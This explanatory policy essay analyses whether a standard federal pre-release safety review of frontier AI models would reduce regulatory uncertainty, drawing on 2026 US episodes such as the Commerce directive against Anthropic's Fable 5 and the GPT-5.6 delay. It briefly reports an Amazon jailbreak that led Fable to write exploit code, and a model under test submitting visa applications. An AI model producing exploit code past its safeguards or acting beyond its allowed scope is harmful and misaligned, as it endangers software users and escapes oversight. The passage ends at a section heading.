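# Would a standard federal safety review of frontier AI models reduce or add regulatory uncertainty?

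## What a safety review is and what regulatory uncertainty means

A pre-release safety review is an examination of an AI model by a government, or by an examiner working under government rules, before the developer offers the model to the public. No US federal statute requires one. In 2026, federal officials still influenced when some of the most capable models reached customers, through voluntary tests, informal requests and export controls. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills to set up a standing review instead. Supporters of a standard review argue that published tests and deadlines would let developers and their investors plan. Opponents expect reviewers to decide unpredictably which models a fast-moving industry can release. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "review" can mean anything from a published report to a licence, and because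 a rule's cost is separate from how predictable it is for firms.

### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four common features: general-purpose function, unusually costly research and development, abilities that criminals can use as readily as honest users, and risks to society as a whole. These features are too vague to decide a legal case, so legislators have turned to numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

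Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a system.

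### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal office that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office shifted its focus towards the potential of commercial AI but kept its safety testing.

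The office's name changed for a second time in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts the episode in detail. The office now appears on its website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the older abbreviation remains common. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of what their models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

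CAISI lacks authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that no statute sets out its role, and that nobody in the government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on its findings. Under current law, a developer could start selling a model the day after it did badly in CAISI's tests, and an objection from another official could keep a model off the market even if it did well.

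### Four kinds of review

The mildest arrangement is published self-assessment, in which the developer examines its own model and publishes what it found. California's SB 53 works this way. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow that framework and, by the day it releases a model, publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The state can penalise a developer that misleads the public or breaks its framework, but the law does not require any official to see the model before release or give any official the power to hold it back.

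Government testing without a power to block goes further. Officials test the model and report what they found, but the developer decides whether to release it. CAISI's agreements work this way, and on paper the executive order of June 2026 does too. It invites developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Such testing can also be mandatory. Carpenter and Ezell point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but did not require its approval.

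An examiner with the power to block a model's release can act on bad results. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Approval before release, also called licensing, is the strongest of the four. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, which is based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft this way. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the same for advanced AI models. Carpenter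 and Ezell argue that testing and veto reinforce each other, because a firm that cannot sell without the tests will run the ones the regulator wants, in the way the regulator wants. For the same reason, they argue that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments before the decision rather than the decision itself.

A power to block and a requirement of approval can each keep a model off the market, but they have different effects when the reviewer does nothing. If officials only have a power to block, the developer can release the model unless they use it, whereas a developer that needs approval must wait until officials grant it. A short-staffed office would therefore cause little delay under a power to block and possibly a great deal under an approval requirement. This makes a statutory deadline, meaning a time limit in law with a stated consequence if the reviewer misses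 it, far more important when approval is required.

The bills make a separate choice about who does the testing. The MONITOR Act relies on government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, while the SAFE draft would have government staff do it. How demanding a bill is overall also depends on more than the power it gives over release. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE as the strongest proposal before Congress, ahead of MONITOR with its full licensing regime, partly because SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

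### Five parts of regulatory uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty means that a firm cannot foresee how a rule will affect it. For frontier AI, it has five parts: coverage (whom the rule applies to), the standard for passing, timing, durability (whether the rule will last), and overlap with other authorities. A reform can reduce uncertainty in one part while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

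The June 2026 order shows how coverage can go wrong, because it applies to "covered frontier models" without defining them. The order left the definition to a classified process for measuring cyber capability, due by 1 August (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days before that date, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed two open questions: what "frontier model" meant and whether the voluntary scheme was really voluntary.

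Writing a compute threshold into a statute helps only to a limited extent. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in an earlier California bill. How to count the computing is also open to dispute, including whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data and whether to count repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved point. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not the other. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training starts that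 the law will apply to it.

The main complaint in 2026 about the standard for passing a review was that nobody outside the government could find one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, looked at two models that had come back after government intervention, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and concluded that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." Cato dislikes government vetting of AI in general, so its conclusion should be discounted somewhat, but the narrower point that outsiders cannot find the standard does not depend on Cato. The White House finished a framework for voluntary testing in August, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the text had still not been released (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, 2026). An unpublished standard may be clear to the officials who apply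 it, but an investor, or a company about to train its first frontier model, cannot plan around it.

The same two models illustrate uncertainty about timing. OpenAI slowed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and Fable was unavailable for weeks before it returned with new restrictions. Timing depends partly on the standard, since a developer that does not know what the examiner wants cannot predict how many rounds of testing it will need. However, if a review had a strict 30-day deadline but a vague test, a firm would know when to expect an answer but could not predict what it would be.

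A rule is least durable when it rests on an executive order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties on AI developers, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Any developer that had built its compliance work around the order lost the basis for that work that day. A statute is harder to undo, although an agency can still rewrite the rules it makes under one.

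Overlap also creates uncertainty, because a developer can satisfy one authority and still have to face another. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and a federal reviewer might want the same information on a different schedule. The law lets the state office designate a federal rule that is roughly as strict or stricter, and a developer that chooses to follow that rule also satisfies California's reporting duty. But if the developer then breaches the federal rule, it also breaches California law. The White House has meanwhile tried to cut back the state laws. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protection against an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" arising from them. Overlap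 exists within the federal government too. Transformer found that evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing office, seem to have had little influence on the department's decision to put export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026.

### Why a slower review can be easier to plan around

Compliance cost is what a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule, such as staff, tests, fees and delayed sales. People easily confuse it with regulatory uncertainty because a firm that complains about a regulator is usually complaining about both. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

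Suppose a standard federal review always takes exactly 30 days. The average delay is 30 days, and the standard deviation, which measures how far delays scatter around their average, is zero. Now suppose that officials instead step in only occasionally, on an ad hoc basis, so that nine releases in ten face no delay and one in ten waits 180 days. The average delay is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 180 = 18 days, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.9 × (0 − 18)² + 0.1 × (180 − 18)², or 54 days.

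The standard review is therefore 12 days slower on average but far easier to plan around. A developer can submit the model a month early and book its computing capacity and customer contracts for a known date. Under the ad hoc regime, it must either leave six months of slack, which it won't need nine times in ten, or risk the delay. A rich developer that can absorb an occasional lost half-year may well prefer the 18-day average, though if it makes ten releases and the delays strike independently, it has a 65% chance of at least one 180-day wait. A start-up with five months of cash might not survive its first such wait. Whether the review reduces uncertainty and whether it is cheaper are therefore separate questions, and the answer to the second can differ from firm to firm.

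The comparison also depends on the numbers assumed. If the chance of a 180-day delay under the ad hoc regime rises above one in six, the standard review is faster on average as well as more predictable. If instead the standard review takes 30 days only half the time and 150 days otherwise, its average delay is 90 days with a standard deviation of 60, which makes it both slower and less predictable than the ad hoc regime. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases a federal review would resemble.

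The example understates the uncertainty under the ad hoc regime because it assumes that the developer knows the odds. In practice, no one knows the chance that officials will object to the next model, and past releases are a poor guide when the models, the officials and their concerns keep changing. The standard deviation of 54 days measures risk when the probabilities are known, so a firm that has to guess them faces more uncertainty than that figure suggests.

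## How the federal government reviewed models in 2026 without a statute

Any standard review would replace an arrangement that federal officials built piece by piece between June and December 2026. It began when the president asked developers, by executive order, to cooperate voluntarily. Within a month, officials also used an export-control letter to force two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

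### The executive order of 2 June

On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of a stricter order because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. The order he signed on 2 June cut the requested access to each new model from 90 days in the earlier draft to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

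Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers could use it to ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model, and help officials choose those partners.

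The 30-day limit applies to how long the government can have access to a model before the trusted partners do. The order does not provide for a pass-or-fail decision, so the 30 days are not a deadline for one. It also sets no interval between the partners' access and the public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing appropriations and left unclear what resources the benchmarking would have.

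Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause does not prohibit such requirements under other legal authority, although a White House official later described it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever authority each department already has by law, and the Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

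### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company said the government had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

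At 5:21pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and its letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers.

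The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new, because many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and all eight that the company tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the eight models, three of them from other developers, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

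The government's stated reason, given in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was instead the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The public learned this from the press, after Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June and Bloomberg published it the next day. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

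Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a fuller official account before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials will not accept. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to understand why officials found this risk unacceptable.

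BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their sign-off and this one had no interagency review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

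It is doubtful whether either ground reached this far. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's source code or its weights, the numbers set in training. BIS had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on many such answers, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the rules let companies share compiled software with foreign nationals, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

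Members of Congress wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask for its legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued.

Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he removed the licence requirement for both models, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. Fable became available again on 1 July.

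By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The government gave little public detail about why it lifted the controls. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. According to Bove (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not have derived a test for its own model from these statements.

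The law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained how the interruption could affect customers. Companies that had built Fable into their own software could lose service without warning, and switching to another model could mean checking contracts and data-handling rules again. Neither the commentary nor Anthropic's two statements put a figure on lost work or revenue. Anthropic's share price cannot be used to estimate the losses either, because the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing but had not yet listed.

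### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios's source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

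OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the most capable version did not reach the critical level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The government had no published threshold to compare with OpenAI's, because the framework required by the June order did not exist yet.

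The limited preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that it was planned for 20 partners and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

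Accounts of how the delay ended differ. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official was right about the order, which did not require OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Commerce force Anthropic's models off the market. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. That makes a request hard to refuse, though fear cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, since Axios's source said the company had begun working with officials on the release before the Anthropic directive.

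Officials restrained OpenAI two weeks after they restrained Anthropic, which suggests that capability mattered and that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Relations had broken down earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Still, officials sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution but made a request to OpenAI, and they have not published a rule that would explain the difference.

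### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House said the voluntary framework was complete, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The officials had no plans to publish it (Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

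The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking problems could train its model to do misleadingly well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn what American officials fear most. Neither risk justifies hiding how a company applies, what the government does with the results or how long each stage takes.

The secrecy also divided the industry. People in the industry were concerned that firms that had not attended the briefing might stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Open-source developers, which publish their models for others to download and modify, had largely missed the preview, and by September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the text to be published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework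 is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September, and it appears to have remained so into December.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord did not include Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, or Amazon, whose researchers had found the Fable jailbreak.

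A new body took charge of the accord within days. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The June order had named neither official. According to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By mid-October it was working to a 120-day deadline and had told developers to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

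The accord originally set out four commitments without dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

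These are the arrangement's first public deadlines for specific actions by developers. They are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also apply to companies rather than to individual models, so they do not help a developer predict when it can release its next model.

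### How predictable the arrangement was

Of the five parts of regulatory uncertainty, the arrangement did worst on the standard for passing and least badly on timing.

The two June cases gave other firms almost no standard to follow. Anthropic satisfied Commerce by blocking one technique and making several promises, and OpenAI satisfied the White House by making changes during private talks. Anthropic argued that if the Amazon finding was enough to justify withdrawing a model, the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Commerce has not restricted the other models that Anthropic said could do the same things, so either it used a different standard or it applied this one unevenly. Anthropic conceded that developers and governments have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

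Coverage was somewhat clearer, at least for the largest developers, who attended the August briefing. The order lets any developer ask whether a model in progress will be covered, but smaller firms cannot read the terms before deciding whether to ask. Even a clear answer would have limited value, because officials intervened against Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 before the framework was complete.

The delays were short, at 18 days for Fable and 13 for GPT-5.6. Both were less than the 30 days that the order allows for early access, and far less than the half-year wait that could put a start-up out of business. A mandatory 30-day review could well have delayed OpenAI longer, unless it ran alongside the company's own testing. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and neither company had a date it could rely on. Altman hoped for a wider release in a "couple of weeks", and it came within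 that time. In Anthropic's case, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote only that the administration wanted Fable back "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). The Fable delay was also more disruptive than its length suggests, because it interrupted a product customers were already using.

The administration's policy was unstable. Between late May and the end of June, it dropped a 90-day review, signed an order that disclaimed licensing, imposed a licence requirement on one company and then removed it. Its allies were also divided. By late June, Sacks, whom Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes as Trump's former AI czar, was warning that restricting access to the best models departed from the president's own strategy. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Individual clearances were no more stable. If the government did approve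 Fable before its launch, as the person close to Anthropic said, that approval lasted three days.

Federal roles also overlapped heavily, even before counting state laws. The two White House offices, BIS and CAISI all took part in the June cases, the order let the NSA designate covered models, and in October the director of national intelligence and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman took over the task force. No single office could give a developer a final answer. In June, according to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that "all relevant parts of the government" had tested and approved GPT-5.6, but no public document identified those parts.

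## The case that a standard review would reduce uncertainty

Supporters of a standard review point to the events of June 2026. They argue that federal officials already decide which frontier models reach the public, without published criteria. A statute could replace that discretion with known tests, time limits and a duty to give reasons, so that developers and their customers could plan. If officials do already have this power, Congress is choosing whether to set written rules for an existing veto, and the usual objection that regulation puts the government in the way of new products is much weaker.

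### The veto that already exists

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, makes this argument most bluntly. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) denies wanting to give the government a standing veto over new models, because this "is already the status quo". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours regulation, likewise describes the June interventions as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". In May, before the executive order existed, Fortune (2026) had reported "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for Anthropic's Mythos.

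The label fits what happened in June well enough, but ARI later applied it too broadly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record supports only two episodes, and in one the White House maintained that OpenAI had never needed permission. Still, even an infrequent veto can affect planning. After June, every frontier developer had to allow for an official objection it could not foresee.

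Supporters also argue that improvised power is hard to predict because it relies on laws written for other purposes. Export law, for example, contains no test of a model's safeguards, so a developer could read all of it and still not know which safeguards would satisfy the Commerce Department. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government governs new technologies with such laws, and they want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

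Sexton also complains of unequal treatment. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, and asks whether a phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to a similar order. He bases the similarity on a comparison of the two models at coding, which is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. His question is still fair, because it can't be answered from any published rule.

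Some of the complaints came from people who had wanted less regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico the improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and that they asked for a formal framework. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) described negotiations with many agencies that were sometimes at odds, though it also reported that the companies and the government praised each other in public.

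Senate Democrats claimed in August that unclear federal policy had pushed more American companies towards Chinese AI, as Gioino (2026) reported. Chinese AI was also cheaper, so some of those companies would probably have switched anyway.

The argument has a gap at its third step, because a new statute does not remove old powers unless Congress says so. The enforcement provisions in the main proposals would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, addresses this by making its procedure the "exclusive means" of federal restriction, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026). Without such a clause, a developer could pass the new review and still have its model restricted under the old powers. A statutory review would also cover every frontier model, whereas officials intervened against only a few in 2026, so total delay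 could rise.

### What the proposals would settle in advance

Most of the case comes from four proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, and Anthropic published a legislative framework on 10 June, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies wrote before the directive against Fable. Third Way and ARI published their proposals in August, with the directive in mind.

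OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) promises "regulatory certainty" through a single national framework that would override state laws on the same frontier safety risks. It would also require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test for four dangers (biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three), hire outside evaluators and answer to an agency. ARI wants the government to set minimum safety standards and send in its own examiners. Third Way wants an examiner to decide whether each new frontier model is safe to release.

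| Proposal | Who is covered | Can the government stop a release? | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models, with thresholds still to be set | No | A deadline in statute; the developer may release if CAISI misses it |
| Anthropic | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Yes, on listed grounds | Fast-tracked court review as an option |
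| ARI | Developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training | Yes | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
| Sexton for Third Way | Any developer releasing a frontier model, defined by training volume and capability | Yes | Decisions must be "time-bound"; no number of days |

The Anthropic and ARI proposals do the most to settle which companies would be covered, because a company can check its own computing and finances against their numerical thresholds. But some firms would be covered by only one of them. For example, a start-up that spends $150 million training a model with 10^26 operations and has no revenue yet would fall under ARI's rules but not Anthropic's. Both proposals would also have an agency revisit the thresholds periodically, so a firm near a threshold could not be sure its status would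 stay the same.

Anthropic offers the most detail on the standard for passing. Its proposed agency could act on four grounds. Three are procedural, and a developer could check them before launch: it failed to publish the required documents, it hired an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or it gave the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is that the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluator finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards running. That is still a matter of judgement, but outsiders could read the reasoning. Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not substitute its own view of the risk. Anthropic presents its limits on the agency as options, however, so Congress might not adopt this one.

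ARI would update its standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the level of safety they require. A developer would know when the rules could change and in which direction, but not by how much. Sexton's proposal guarantees that someone will decide whether a model is safe enough, but he does not say what evidence would show this, so the proposal does not tell a developer how to prepare.

ARI's emergency procedure is the clearest contrast with what happened in June. Only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Under this procedure, the government would have had to seek an extension of the 12 June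 Fable directive by the evening of 15 June or let it lapse. The court might have kept the directive in force for longer than the 18 days it actually lasted, but Anthropic could have contested the evidence in court.

However, ARI's blueprint also calls for further development or deployment to stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, and it sets no time limit. A developer could therefore be released from an emergency order within days and still wait indefinitely over a disagreement about safeguards.

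Sexton's "time-bound" decisions raise a similar problem. They include decisions to release a model as well as decisions to block one, and Sexton wants both to be reversible as far as possible. This would help a blocked developer, but a customer building on an approved model would know that the approval might expire. Sexton lists this feature under flexibility, which is a reasonable aim for a young technology, though it conflicts with the predictability he wants elsewhere.

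None of these rules would be permanent. ARI's regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so firms would know in advance when the rules might lapse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that much more aggressive rules may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. An investor who believes him would have reason to plan for further legislation.

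### Whether the reviewer may block

OpenAI disagrees with the other three about what should happen after a bad result. Under its blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. OpenAI used to favour a stronger approach, and in 2023 it openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

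A review with a hard deadline and no veto gives a developer the most predictable release date available. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that this "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. It would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, because an overloaded office would miss its deadlines and developers would release their models anyway. Publicity and later lawsuits might discipline developers in ordinary cases, but they can't undo a catastrophe.

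Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This need not add much uncertainty. If a hypothetical 30-day review could be extended only once, by 15 days, a developer would know on the first day that it would wait at most 45 days.

OpenAI's design may also provide less certainty than it seems to. If CAISI finds that a model would give attackers serious help and the developer releases it anyway, officials who believe the finding could still turn to export controls, and the published evaluation would strengthen their case. The Anthropic and ARI designs look better on this point because they would give officials a power to block releases on listed grounds, which has known limits, provided that Congress also stops officials from using export controls for the same purpose.

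Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He says frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fall short. The comparison makes Anthropic's framework sound stricter than it is. The FAA has to approve an aircraft, whereas the agency in Anthropic's framework would have to find a violation, and in one version win a lawsuit, before it could act. A new model would not need individual clearance, because the outside evaluator would mainly review a risk report that the developer publishes every six months.

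Third Way's proposal comes closest to a true approval regime, because a model that failed its review could not be sold. A slow reviewer would also do the most harm under this proposal, and Sexton sets no consequence for a late decision. He recognises the danger, noting that frontier models appear every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years.

The allies also disagree about who should examine the models. Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private auditors. He argues that CAISI could use classified information more easily, but that letting it decide would leave room for more White House interference of the kind he sees in the Fable directive. Private auditors might resist political pressure better, but the developers would be paying them. ARI wants to start with government examiners because there is no healthy market in private auditors. Anthropic would start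 with outside evaluators and let a government team supplement or replace them later.

The promised certainty would come some time after the statute passed, no matter who examined the models. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. OpenAI supports making evaluations mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as a precedent. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

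### The developers' interest in binding their rivals

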